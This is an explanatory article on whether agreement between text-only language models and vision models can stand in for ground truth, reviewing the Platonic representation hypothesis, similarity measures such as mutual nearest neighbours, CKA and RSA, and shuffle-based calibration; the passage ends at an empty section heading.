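# Agreement between text-only and vision models as a substitute for ground truth

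## Why a vision model is used where no answer key exists

Cross-modal agreement is the degree to which a language model and an image model place matching items in similar relations to one another. If a language model puts the captions of two photographs close together, and an image model puts the photographs themselves close together, the models agree about that pair. Papers usually call this "alignment", which is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human values. Researchers measure it to find out whether a model that has processed only text has learned the structure of the world the text describes. Most of that structure has no independent record to check against, so they use the image model as a substitute for one.

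### What the two kinds of model learn from

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers and computes its output from that list. The list is the network's representation (or embedding) of the input. One can treat it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries: 4,096 to 8,192 in Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. A single entry usually tells a researcher little. The useful information lies in which points are near which, and Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, accordingly describe a representation $f$ by its kernel, the table of similarities it assigns to every pair of inputs:

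$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which for vectors of equal length is largest when they point the same way. Two networks can produce nearly the same table even if their vectors have different values and different numbers of dimensions. A text model can therefore be compared with an image model by giving photographs to the image model and their captions to the text model, then comparing the tables.

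A text-only model is trained on text, without any images. Models like Llama-2 are trained on about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict each token from the text before it. Anything such a model learns about dogs comes from sentences in which people mention them.

A vision-only model is trained on images without captions. One training method, the masked autoencoder (MAE), hides patches of an image and trains the network to reconstruct them. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) instead fed different crops of the same image to two copies of a network, a "student" and a slowly updated "teacher", and trained the student to match the teacher's output. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled this method up to 7 billion parameters. Both DINO models appear often in comparisons with language models.

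CLIP, a widely used image model from OpenAI, does not belong in this group. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts. For each batch of N pairs, an image network and a text network learned together to identify the N true pairings among the N × N possible ones, by pulling the vectors of true pairs together and pushing the rest apart. Captions therefore influenced which images CLIP places near each other, so some of its agreement with a language model comes from both having learned from text.

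*Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2023) keeps its CLIP results separate for this reason. The separation is not complete, though, because the main comparison includes image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into named classes, and a class name is a sort of one-word caption. Those classifiers matched the language models better than the MAE networks did, though the two kinds of vision model also differ in other ways.

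### Scoring a representation against known values

Ground truth, in this field, means an external structure measured independently of the model, such as coordinates, dates or the physical properties of colours. Where it exists, researchers can score a representation in two ways.

One is to fit a probe, a deliberately simple readout. Put the representations of many items into a matrix $A$, one row per item, and the known values into a matrix $Y$. The usual linear probe is the set of weights $W$ that minimises

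$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

where the second term keeps the weights small and so limits how much the probe can memorise. The test is on items that played no part in the fitting. The score $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions capture: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time.

The other way, which requires no fitting, is to correlate the true distances between all pairs of items with the model's distances between the same pairs.

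Cities are the standard example of a case where the true answers are known. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 and fitted probes for latitude and longitude. On held-out places, the largest model reached an $R^2$ of 0.911. Because they had the true coordinates, they could also test whether the model only marks which country a place is in, with the rest of the geography coming from the coordinates used to fit the probe. When they withheld whole countries from the fitting, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, which is clearly worse but still far from the 0.5 that random guessing gives. People disagree about what such scores show, and fixed word vectors, with no language model involved, already reach 0.50 to 0.59 according to Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*. But everyone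 in that debate scores against the same known coordinates.

### No coordinates for "dog"

A zoologist would put "dog" next to "wolf", a pet shop owner would put it next to "cat", and a farmer might put it next to "horse". Each is right in its way, and no measurement settles which distance a good representation should reproduce. "Kitchen" is harder still, since a room is a kitchen mostly because of what people do there, and "sadness" has no location or outline at all.

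Labels help only a little. Barenholtz sorted short stories by which of twelve emotions a character feels, and one label per story is enough to check that sorting. But labeling a story as sad doesn't show whether sadness is closer to fear or to tiredness, and a picture of the world consists of relations like these. Similarity ratings from people would be a good standard for how people sort concepts, but not an independent measurement of what the concepts refer to.

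Correlating distances requires a second list of distances, which can come from any source without changing the arithmetic. If there is no ground-truth list for words like "dog" and "kitchen", a researcher can take one from a model trained on pictures.

The motive for using a vision model came from a dispute about whether text alone can connect words to the world. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that it cannot, because meaning is a relation between language and something outside it. The paper compares a language model to an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns to predict the replies, but still could not pick out a coconut placed in front of it.

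If that is right, Li and colleagues reason, a language model's space should be unrelated to an image model's. They found a partial resemblance instead. Language models and unsupervised image models train on independent data, they write, and "The only common source of bias is the world." They draw the strong conclusion that any similarity must come from the world.

### The inference in four steps

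Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following:

1. The text model and the vision model agree.
2. The method of measurement did not produce the agreement.
3. The agreement has a common cause in what the two models learned.
4. That cause is the structure of the world.

How much the models agree depends on how fine the comparison is. With few test items, two models can pick the same nearest neighbour only because the set contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a larger collection. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model, given the caption, finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Both answers are sensible, but they don't match. The rival account is therefore that the models share a rough sorting into categories and little else. Even the 2024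 measurements that made famous the idea that such models converge reached a score of only 0.16, where 1 would be full overlap.

The agreement between models could instead be a measurement artifact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some popular similarity scores rise simply because a model has more dimensions, even when the two representations are unrelated. Depth has a similar effect. Researchers commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers mean more chances of a high score by luck. Bigger models have more dimensions and more layers, so a trend of growing agreement with size could come partly from how agreement is measured.

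Even if the agreement survives that correction, much of it may come from the captions. The language model in these experiments receives only a caption, typically written for the photograph by someone who chose what to mention. If the writer names the main object and the vision model also groups pictures by main object, the two models will agree partly because of the writer's choice. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann et al., 2026) finds that more capable language models agree more strongly with vision models when the captions are clean and informative, and that this trend is much weaker when they are short and noisy. Captions can't be the whole explanation, because the language model still has to place "a puppy by the sea" near "a dog on the beach" without help. But they link the two models at test time, so evidence for a common cause in training has to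 show agreement beyond what the captions produce.

Shared data and human selection could also explain the agreement, and the premise of independent data looks weak here. Oquab and colleagues gathered 1.2 billion unique images from crawled web pages, a kind of source also used to train language models, and kept those that resembled pictures in curated sets such as ImageNet. DINOv3's 1.689 billion training images came from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), an evaluation of vision models on ultrasound scans. Neither training set included captions, but people had still chosen what to photograph and post, much as they or others chose what to write about. Suppose people photograph dogs on sofas far more often than dogs in the street, and write about them in the same proportion. Both models would then put "dog" close to "sofa", and so agree. Human habits are part of the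 world too, but they aren't the equivalent of a latitude, which is what the comparison was meant to find.

How much we can learn about the world from agreement therefore depends on how much agreement we would expect from these rival explanations alone. A better similarity score helps with the artifact but not with the sofa example.

### The platonic representation hypothesis and its two parts

The best-known version of the inference is the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. It holds that networks with different training objectives, data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, meaning the joint distribution over the events that generate the data (roughly, what tends to occur together with what). Huh and colleagues treat an image X and a text Y as two projections of the same world, Z. Because both come from Z, models trained on only one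 of them should still develop more similar representations as they grow and train on more varied data and tasks.

The hypothesis makes two separate claims. The first is that all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. Bansal and colleagues had earlier called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line about happy families. The second is that this shared representation reflects the underlying reality.

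Most of the explanation Huh and colleagues offer concerns why models resemble each other. They argue that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, that larger networks are more likely to reach the best available solution, and that networks favour simple solutions, especially when they are large. All three pressures would also make two networks more alike if they were trained on skewed data. To connect the resemblance to reality, Huh and colleagues add that a model captures the process that generated its data more accurately as the amount of data grows. That is plausible if the data sample the world fairly, but much less so if everyone's data are skewed the same way. They list a "sociological bias" among the limits of their case. AI researchers often aim for human-like systems, which could produce convergence on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence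 are possible.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives conditions under which separately trained models provably learn the same representation, up to a rotation. (JEPAs are networks that learn by predicting one representation from another.) The two modalities must render the same world, and the pairs of inputs that training treats as belonging together must relate the same states of that world. The paper proves that a shared world leads to agreement under those conditions. Using agreement in place of ground truth requires the reverse inference, from agreement to a shared world, which the proof does not establish.

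*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) contrasts two meanings of "representation". In engineering, a representation is any internal encoding that a model can use. Philosophers also require something that fixes what the encoding is about. Landau and Keren borrow an example from Jerry Fodor, in which a certain state occurs when a dog is in view and also when a horse is in view under poor lighting. We cannot tell from correlation alone whether the state stands for dogs or for dogs-and-badly-lit-horses. They conclude that the evidence of convergence fits a more modest reading equally well, in which large bodies of data lead different models to organise information in similar, useful ways, whether or not reality itself is organised like that. Two models could also agree perfectly because both treat the badly lit horse as a dog, and detecting the error would require knowing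 which animal was in the picture, which is the information an answer key provides.

Disagreement is no easier to interpret than agreement. A photograph of a street does not usually reveal its latitude, so a text model could represent the world's geography accurately without matching any vision model. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this problem with a reviewer's example, the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is very hard to convey in a photograph. They suggest that the information two kinds of input share limits how closely their representations can agree. That limit may be high for "dog". Images can show sadness through faces and postures, but a low score for "sadness" could mean either that the text model represents it inaccurately or that the images leave most of it out.

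## How agreement is measured, and what the 2024 study found

Researchers measure agreement between a text model and an image model by comparing the models' tables of similarities. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University calls this "measuring the similarity of similarities". There are many ways to do this, and they can give different results for the same two models. In most of the later debate, researchers either use or criticize the procedure that Huh and colleagues chose in 2024.

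### From photographs and captions to vectors

The test items came from the Wikipedia-based Image Text dataset (WIT), which pairs images from Wikipedia with their accompanying text. It holds 37.6 million image-text examples in 108 languages, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs as the gallery, the set in which the procedure looks for nearest neighbours. Images and captions in the gallery match one to one. Koepke and colleagues point out that the 2024 paper relies on this matching without stating it.

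The photographs go into the vision model and the captions into the language model. Both are transformers, networks that split an input into tokens and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, but the comparison needs a single vector for the whole caption, so Huh and colleagues averaged the token vectors. The measured agreement depends partly on how that single vector is obtained. They also tried using only the last token's vector, and found no strong agreement with the vision models. When they first placed the caption inside a prompt ending "This is an image of a" and then used the last token's vector, the trends resembled those from averaging, with slightly lower scores.

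A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a token. It also adds a class token, which corresponds to no patch and collects information from all of them. The class token's vector serves as a ready-made summary of the whole image.

The vectors that transformers produce tend to contain a few extremely large values, which could dominate a similarity calculation, so Huh and colleagues truncated values above the 95th percentile. They also scaled every vector to length one, so the similarity of two items depends only on the angle between their vectors.

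There is no theory of which layer in a language model should correspond to which layer in a vision model. Huh and colleagues borrowed the search over all pairs of layers from Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with brain recordings, and kept the highest score. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 give 768 pairs. The candidates also included all the layers joined together.

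Herbst and colleagues found that DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B, a newer language model from Alibaba, matched best on the Wikipedia pairs at layer 21 of the vision model and layer 30 of the language model. The final layers never produced the highest score and sometimes scored far below it. A published score therefore describes the best-matching pair of layers, usually late but not last, so two models with a fairly high score may agree much less at the layers that produce their outputs.

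### Counting shared neighbours

Take one item $i$, a photograph with its caption. Find the $k$ photographs that the vision model places closest to this photograph, and call that set $N_{\text{img}}(i)$. Then find the $k$ captions that the language model places closest to this caption, and call that set $N_{\text{txt}}(i)$. Since photographs and captions come in pairs, both sets are lists of item numbers, and one can count how many numbers appear in both. The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours in common over all $n$ items:

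$$m_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_{\text{img}}(i) \cap N_{\text{txt}}(i)|}{k}$$

The vertical bars mean the number of items in the set. A score of 1 means every item has the same $k$ neighbours in both models, and 0 means no item shares any neighbours between the two models. Huh and colleagues used $k = 10$.

The score depends only on which items are in the two sets of ten neighbours, not on their order or their distance from the original item. A neighbour that the vision model ranks third and the language model ranks eleventh contributes nothing, just as if the language model had ranked it nine-hundredth. Stretching or bending either space doesn't change the score as long as every item keeps the same ten neighbours.

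The terminology in this literature is a bit loose. A summary table in the 2024 paper describes the score as "intersection over union", which would mean dividing by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined and would give lower values. The paper's formula instead divides by $k$, as do Koepke and colleagues and Gröger and colleagues in their reruns. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "mutual nearest neighbours" differently, to mean two points from different spaces that are each among the other's nearest neighbours. Finding such pairs requires measuring the distance from an image vector to a text vector, which the 2024 score never does.

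### A made-up example with five pairs

Suppose the gallery has five captioned photographs:

- A: a dog on a beach
- B: a puppy on a sofa
- C: a cat on a sofa
- D: a boat on a beach
- E: a toy boat on a shelf

The vision model in this invented case goes mostly by setting, so the two beach pictures are close together and so are the three indoor ones. The language model goes mostly by subject, with the animals in one cluster and the boats in another. With $k = 2$, the neighbour sets might be these:

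| Item | Two nearest in the vision model | Two nearest in the language model | In both | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, D | B, C | B | 0.5 |
| B | C, E | A, C | C | 0.5 |
| C | B, E | A, B | B | 0.5 |
| D | A, E | A, E | A, E | 1 |
| E | B, C | A, D | none | 0 |

The shares add up to 2.5, and dividing by five items gives a score of 0.5.

The two models organise the pictures quite differently, and their score of 0.5 in the table is no evidence of agreement, because random pairing would give the same score on average. Each item has only four possible neighbours, and each model picks two of them. If someone shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their photographs, each neighbour the vision model picked would still have a 2 in 4 chance of being among the language model's two. In general, the chance level for $k$ neighbours among $n$ items is $k/(n-1)$, as Gröger and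 colleagues prove. For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, that is just under 0.01.

### Two measures that use every pair

The older alternatives, CKA and RSA, compare all the relations among the items, including those between items that are far apart.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the tables of similarities described earlier, $K$ for the images and $L$ for the captions. One first centres each table by subtracting averages until every row and column has a mean of zero. Writing $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the centred tables,

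$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde K_{ij} \tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

Lu and colleagues describe this as the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treating each table as one long vector. It ranges from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when the tables are proportional. CKA stays the same if a model's space is rotated or uniformly enlarged, but changes if the space is stretched along one axis.

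A high CKA means that pairs with an unusually high or low similarity in one model also have one in the other. The formula multiplies entries together, so the largest ones count most, and these reflect the directions in which a model's vectors vary most. If the difference between pictures of people and everything else accounts for most of the variation in both models, CKA will be high even if they arrange the pictures of people in completely different ways.

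Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers used it to compare patterns of brain activity. For each model, one lists the distances between all pairs of items, which makes $n(n-1)/2$ entries, and then correlates the two lists. The usual version correlates ranks:

$$\text{RSA} = \text{corr}\big(\text{rank}(d_{\text{img}}),\ \text{rank}(d_{\text{txt}})\big)$$

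Here $d_{\text{img}}$ and $d_{\text{txt}}$ are the two lists of distances. This is the distance correlation described earlier, with a second model in place of the ground truth. RSA is high when both models order the pairs the same way, from most to least alike. It uses only ranks, so it ignores how much further apart one pair is than another. But every pair has equal weight, and nearly all of the 523,776 pairs in a gallery of 1,024 items are between things that are barely related.

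The three measures can respond differently to the same change in the five-photograph example. Suppose the language model placed the two boats ten times further from the three animals, while the order of all ten distances stayed the same. The neighbour score would still be 0.5, because the neighbour sets would not change, and the rank version of RSA would also stay the same. CKA would change, because nearly all the variation in the language model's table would now lie between boats and animals. The CKA score would then mostly depend on whether the vision model also separates boats from animals.

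### Why Huh and colleagues counted neighbours

Huh and colleagues tried CKA before the neighbour score and found only a "very weak trend of alignment between models", even among models of the same modality. Bansal and colleagues, whose work on vision models supplied the "Anna Karenina" label, had run into the same difficulty and used a different technique.

Huh and colleagues defend the switch by arguing that CKA is too strict. To score well on it, two models must agree even on how similar an orange is to Bill Gates, which may not matter. The argument has some force, because people who understand both fruit and software executives could give any number for that similarity, and no fact would make one number correct.

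The 2024 study also shows how CKA and the neighbour score are related. A variant of CKA, called CKNNA, uses only pairs of items that are neighbours in both models. If the neighbourhood includes the whole gallery, CKNNA is ordinary CKA. If every neighbour counts equally, it is essentially the neighbour score. As the neighbourhood shrank from about a thousand items to a few, the rise in agreement with language-model quality became clearer and more consistent. So the weak trend and the strong one seem to come from comparing the same models over different ranges.

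Other measures only partly supported the choice. When Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with one another, most of the measures they tried were highly correlated. When they compared vision models with language models, the results depended on the measure and on the task used to train the vision model.

The test still doesn't match the hypothesis. On their project page, Huh and colleagues count two representations as the same if their kernels are the same, and a kernel includes the similarity of every pair of items, even the orange and Bill Gates. The neighbour score uses only each item's relations to its ten nearest neighbours and leaves out its relations to the other 1,013 items. Huh and colleagues settled on this score after CKA had shown little alignment, so the results are better read as evidence about neighbourhoods than about whole representations.

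A neighbour score can be high even when the overall layouts differ, which matters if agreement is to replace an answer key. If you cut up a map of Europe along its national borders and put the countries back in random positions, most towns away from the borders would keep their ten nearest neighbours. The neighbour score between the true map and the scrambled one would be close to 1, but latitudes read off the scrambled map would be badly wrong. A probe fitted to coordinates tests the overall layout.

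### The 2024 results

In the part of the study that covered only vision models, Huh and colleagues tested the 78 models, which differed in design, training method and data, on 19 image-classification tasks. They counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80 percent of the best result among the 78. Then they computed the neighbour score between models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved many tasks agreed closely with one another, while the weak models varied a lot.

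This similarity alone is weak evidence about the world, since strong models trained on the same data could become alike by learning the data's quirks, as Quanta Magazine explains. Comparing vision models with language models is a harder test.

The language models came in several sizes from three families: BLOOM, a multilingual model built by an open research collaboration; LLaMA, Meta's predecessor to Llama-2; and OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of it. Against these Huh and colleagues set five families of vision transformers:

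- classifiers trained on ImageNet-21K, a large version of ImageNet
- masked autoencoders (MAE)
- DINOv2
- CLIP
- CLIP after further training ("fine-tuning") to classify ImageNet pictures

Only MAE and DINOv2 learned without captions or class names. Gröger and colleagues reran the experiment with the same model families, which gave 204 pairs of models.

Huh and colleagues ranked the language models by how well each predicted four million tokens of web text. They measured this in bits per byte, the average amount of information still needed to identify each byte of the text given the model's predictions, so lower is better. Agreement with the vision models rose roughly linearly as prediction improved. Better vision models also agreed more with the language models. The highest agreement score was about 0.16.

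CLIP agreed with the language models more than the other vision models did. This is expected of a model trained on captions, and it is a useful check that the score responds to a link with language. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet lowered its agreement, although class names are words too. A likely reason, which Huh and colleagues did not test, is that a class name contains much less information than a caption. Sorting pictures into fixed classes doesn't require a network to keep information about the setting or the activity, which captions often include.

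The researchers then tested whether language models that agree more with a vision model also do better on other tasks. They reasoned that this should be true if models are converging on a more accurate picture of reality. They added newer language models, including LLaMA 3, Gemma and Mistral, and used DINOv2 as the vision model. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, performance rose linearly with agreement. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, performance stayed low among models with little agreement, then rose steeply as agreement increased further.

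These benchmarks have answer keys, so this is the closest the 2024 experiments on language models come to an outside check, but the check is indirect. Larger and better-trained models do better at almost everything, and any two quantities that grow with scale will correlate across models of different sizes. HellaSwag's key also only identifies which ending fits a scene, so it can't be used to check whether "dog" belongs nearer to "wolf" or to "cat".

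The relation to mathematics has not held up well. Herbst and colleagues repeated the comparison with 21 language models and DINOv3, using photographs with detailed captions. Agreement correlated with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, and on ARC, a set of school science questions (0.73 for ARC), but they found no significant correlation with GSM8K scores. They suggest that agreement with a vision model is related more to knowledge about the world than to general ability. This would support the idea that agreement reflects something about the world, but their result has the same problem with scale as the original one.

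### What a score of 0.16 means

Huh and colleagues leave open whether their top score shows strong agreement, with the rest of the gap being "noise", or poor agreement "with major differences left to explain".

A score of 0.16 means that a photograph and its caption share an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours. Random pairing would produce about 0.1. Koepke and colleagues got a score of 0.135 on the same 1,024 pairs with a mid-sized DINOv2 and a small OpenLLaMA, so the order of magnitude is reproducible. A score of 1 is not a realistic target, because even two good models of the same kind don't reach it. Herbst and colleagues found that two vision models peaked at 0.538 on the Wikipedia pairs and that two language models reached about 0.5. The best score between DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B was 0.143, a bit more than a quarter of the peak for the two vision models.

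The agreement is well above zero but well below that between models of the same kind. Whether noise explains the shortfall depends largely on the test items, and critics' descriptions of these have opposite implications. Alexei Efros, a co-author of Koepke and colleagues' paper and a former adviser to three of the four people behind the hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine that the images and texts in the Wikipedia set contain very similar information by design, unlike most of what people see and read. If so, the score of 0.16 may be higher than more typical material would produce. Herbst and colleagues describe the captions in the same set as short and noisy, in which case the score may be too low. A single set of 1,024 pairs cannot settle this. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the 2024 paper, accepts that the choice of test data remains an open problem, but he finds the cases where models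 converge more compelling than those where they may not.

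## How much agreement chance and model size produce

A score of 0.16 is well above chance, but the Platonic hypothesis is about agreement rising as models improve. Better models are mostly bigger, so the two side effects of size mentioned earlier, from width (dimensions per layer) and depth (number of layers), could produce this rise by themselves. Gröger and colleagues work out how large these effects can be and how to correct for them.

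### Wide layers raise the floor of CKA

Take two unrelated sets of vectors for the same $n$ items, one with $d_x$ dimensions and the other with $d_y$. Across the items, compute how far each dimension of one set rises and falls with each dimension of the other. The results fill a table with $d_x \times d_y$ entries, the cross-covariance $C$. If all the dimensions are independent and have a variance of one, every entry would be zero with unlimited data. With $n$ items each entry misses zero by a little, and its square averages $1/(n-1)$. The squares add up to

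$$\mathbb{E}\,\|C\|^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

With 1,024 items, a typical entry is about 0.03. But a vision layer with 1,024 dimensions and a language layer with 4,096 have over four million entries between them, and the squares of those entries add up to about 4,100.

Linear CKA is this sum divided by a similar quantity computed within each model, and the division doesn't cancel the effect. A short calculation, which is not from the paper, gives the size of the floor in the simplest case. Suppose both sets have $d$ dimensions filled with independent Gaussian noise of equal variance. The top of the fraction is then about $d^2/n$ and the bottom about $d + d^2/n$, so

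$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d/n}{1 + d/n}$$

Two sets of pure noise get a CKA of about 0.5 when they have as many dimensions as items, and 0.8 when they have four times as many dimensions.

Real representations are not noise spread evenly over all directions, so their floor is usually lower than this. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over random pairings:

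$$\text{floor} = \frac{\sqrt{P_x P_y}}{n-1}$$

Here $P_x$ and $P_y$ are the two models' participation ratios, which measure how many directions a representation uses. If nearly all the variation in a layer with 4,096 dimensions lies evenly along ten of them, its participation ratio is about 10. Two such layers would have a floor of 0.01. Width therefore matters to the extent that a wider model spreads its variation over more directions. Gröger and colleagues tested real vision models from two families on the same 1,024 images and found that the correction CKA needed grew with width (a correlation of 0.88).

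The inflation also affects representations that are related. Gröger and colleagues construct a case in which two models share part of their signal and the true CKA is well below 1. If the number of items stays fixed while the models get wider, the computed CKA rises towards 1. A CKA of 0.9 between two very wide models could therefore come from a strong relation or a weak one.

The neighbour score avoids most of this, because its floor, $k/(n-1)$, doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, $d$. A researcher can keep $k$ the same in every comparison, but $d$ depends on the model. RSA also has no floor that depends on $d$, and in simulations with unrelated data it stayed near zero at every width.

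### Deep models offer more chances of a match

Searching for the best-matching layers raises the score even of unrelated models, because the highest of many chance scores is above the average one. Gröger and colleagues prove an upper limit for the expected maximum over $M$ pairs of layers:

$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\max}] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ describes how much chance scores vary, and $C$ is now a constant. This is an upper bound, so the actual rise can be smaller. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the maximum would rise roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$. The best of 144 scores (two models with 12 layers each) would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 768 (32 layers against 24) about 3.2. Neighbouring layers in a real network resemble each other, so the effective number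 of independent scores is smaller.

Layer selection adds very little to the neighbour score. Assuming the items are independent, a chance score varies by only about 0.001, so picking the best of 768 raises it from 0.010 to about 0.013. Chance and layer selection together can't produce a score near 0.16.

CKA is more easily inflated by comparing many layers, because chance already raises the score for every pair of layers, and deeper models usually have wider layers, which raise it further. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers and eight times as many dimensions as items. The highest CKA across layer pairs rose with the number of layers.

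### Calibration by shuffling

One could try to derive the right correction for each measure, but the result would depend on details such as how the researcher normalised the vectors. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate the effect of chance by shuffling the data:

1. Compute the score for the true pairs, including the search over layers. Call it $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the captions among the photographs, using the same shuffle for every layer, and repeat the whole computation, search included. Do this several hundred times.
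3. Sort the shuffled scores together with the true one and find the value at the 95th percentile. This is the threshold $\tau$. With 500 shuffles there are 501 scores, and $\tau$ is the 476th from the bottom.
4. Rescale the true score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

Shuffling preserves each model's representation, including its dimensions, clusters and outliers, and destroys only the link between a photograph and its caption. Step 2 has to include the search over layers. When Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, unrelated models with more layers still scored higher.

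Given the estimate above, 0.013 is a plausible threshold for the 2024 study's top score of 0.16. Calibration would lower that score only slightly, to $(0.16 - 0.013)/(1 - 0.013)$, or about 0.149.

CKA can behave very differently, and calibration can put a larger model below a smaller one even when the larger model's raw score is higher. In an invented example, a small language model has a best CKA of 0.60 with some vision model, and the threshold is 0.40. Its calibrated score is $0.20/0.60$, or 0.33. A larger language model has a best CKA of 0.70, but its threshold is 0.62, so its calibrated score is $0.08/0.38$, or 0.21.

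The method assumes that under the "no relation" scenario any caption could equally well go with any photograph. Gröger and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the items come in groups, and that the shuffles should then preserve the groups. A plain shuffle is also a weak baseline. If a gallery contained fifty football photographs, two models that only separated football from everything else would easily score above it. Testing for agreement beyond such a category would require shuffling captions within it.

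### The 2024 experiment after calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this to the 204 pairs of models in their rerun of the 2024 experiment. For each measure, they correlated the agreement score with the language model's capability, ranked by how well it predicts web text. One of the added measures, Procrustes distance, rotates one model's points to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. Calibrating it takes a lot of computation, so they used it only for the 48 pairs that include a DINOv2 model.

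| Measure | Correlation with capability, before | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, $k = 10$ | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The measures that use all pairs of items lose much of their trend, while those that use only neighbours keep theirs. Gröger and colleagues found the same difference when they replaced the photographs with video clips and the image models with video models.

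They describe the global trend as having largely disappeared, which is a bit strong for linear CKA, where the correlation is still 0.45. After calibration, all 204 pairs still agreed more than shuffled pairs do, on both CKA and the neighbour score, so the vision and language models do resemble each other globally to some degree. The dispute is over whether this resemblance grows as language models get better.

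### Shared neighbours instead of shared distances

Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which says that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them. The Platonic hypothesis implies this weaker claim, because two models with identical geometry also have identical neighbours.

Gröger and colleagues tested how local the agreement is by varying the number of neighbours, $k$. Agreement stayed above chance up to $k = 100$, but its rise with language model capability was clearest at $k = 10$ and flattened as $k$ grew. So better language models mainly agree more with vision models about which items are closest.

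In the second test, Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs and is sensitive to how close they are. The raw scores were near 1, but fell to about zero after calibration. They conclude that the models agree on who the neighbours are but not on how near they are. The test is less decisive than it looks, because with such a narrow setting almost every pair of different items gets a similarity near zero in both models. This made the raw scores high and left very little for the calibrated score to detect.

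You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, have a better test of the same point. They start from the ordinary neighbour score and give each shared neighbour a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its distance:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d_{\text{img}} - \log \tilde d_{\text{txt}}|}{\tau}\right)$$

The distances are first put on a common scale. Here $\tau$ sets the tolerance for differences between them, and smaller values are stricter. If the two distances differ by 10 percent, the neighbour keeps a weight of 0.91 at a tolerance of 1, 0.39 at 0.1, and almost nothing at 0.01. Averaged over the 204 pairs of models, the calibrated score kept 85.6 percent of its original value at a tolerance of 1, 39.2 percent at 0.1 and 5.8 percent at 0.01. This is roughly the pattern to expect if two models' distances to a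 shared neighbour typically differed by about 10 percent, with some pairs much closer and others further off. In spaces with many dimensions, most distances tend to fall within a narrow range, so a 10 percent difference may be large.

A stricter weight lowers the score by construction, but the rise with model size also became flatter as the tolerance shrank. As models get larger, their agreement on which items are neighbours increases much more than their agreement on the distances.

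Gröger and colleagues suggest that different training methods change the scale of a model's distances but not their order. If so, a suitable curve could convert one model's distances into another's. Shi and colleagues tried this on 136 pairs of vision and language models. They first fitted a straight line between the two sets of squared distances, then allowed any curve that preserves the order. The curve explained at most about 0.1 percent more of the discrepancy than the line did. The models therefore disagree about which pairs of items are further apart, and changing the scale cannot remove that disagreement.

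If the Aristotelian hypothesis is right, a vision model might help check whether a language model puts "dog" among suitable neighbours. Even setting aside whether the vision model is correct, it would be a poor standard for how far "dog" should be from "wolf" compared with "cat".

### Can calibration remove a real trend?

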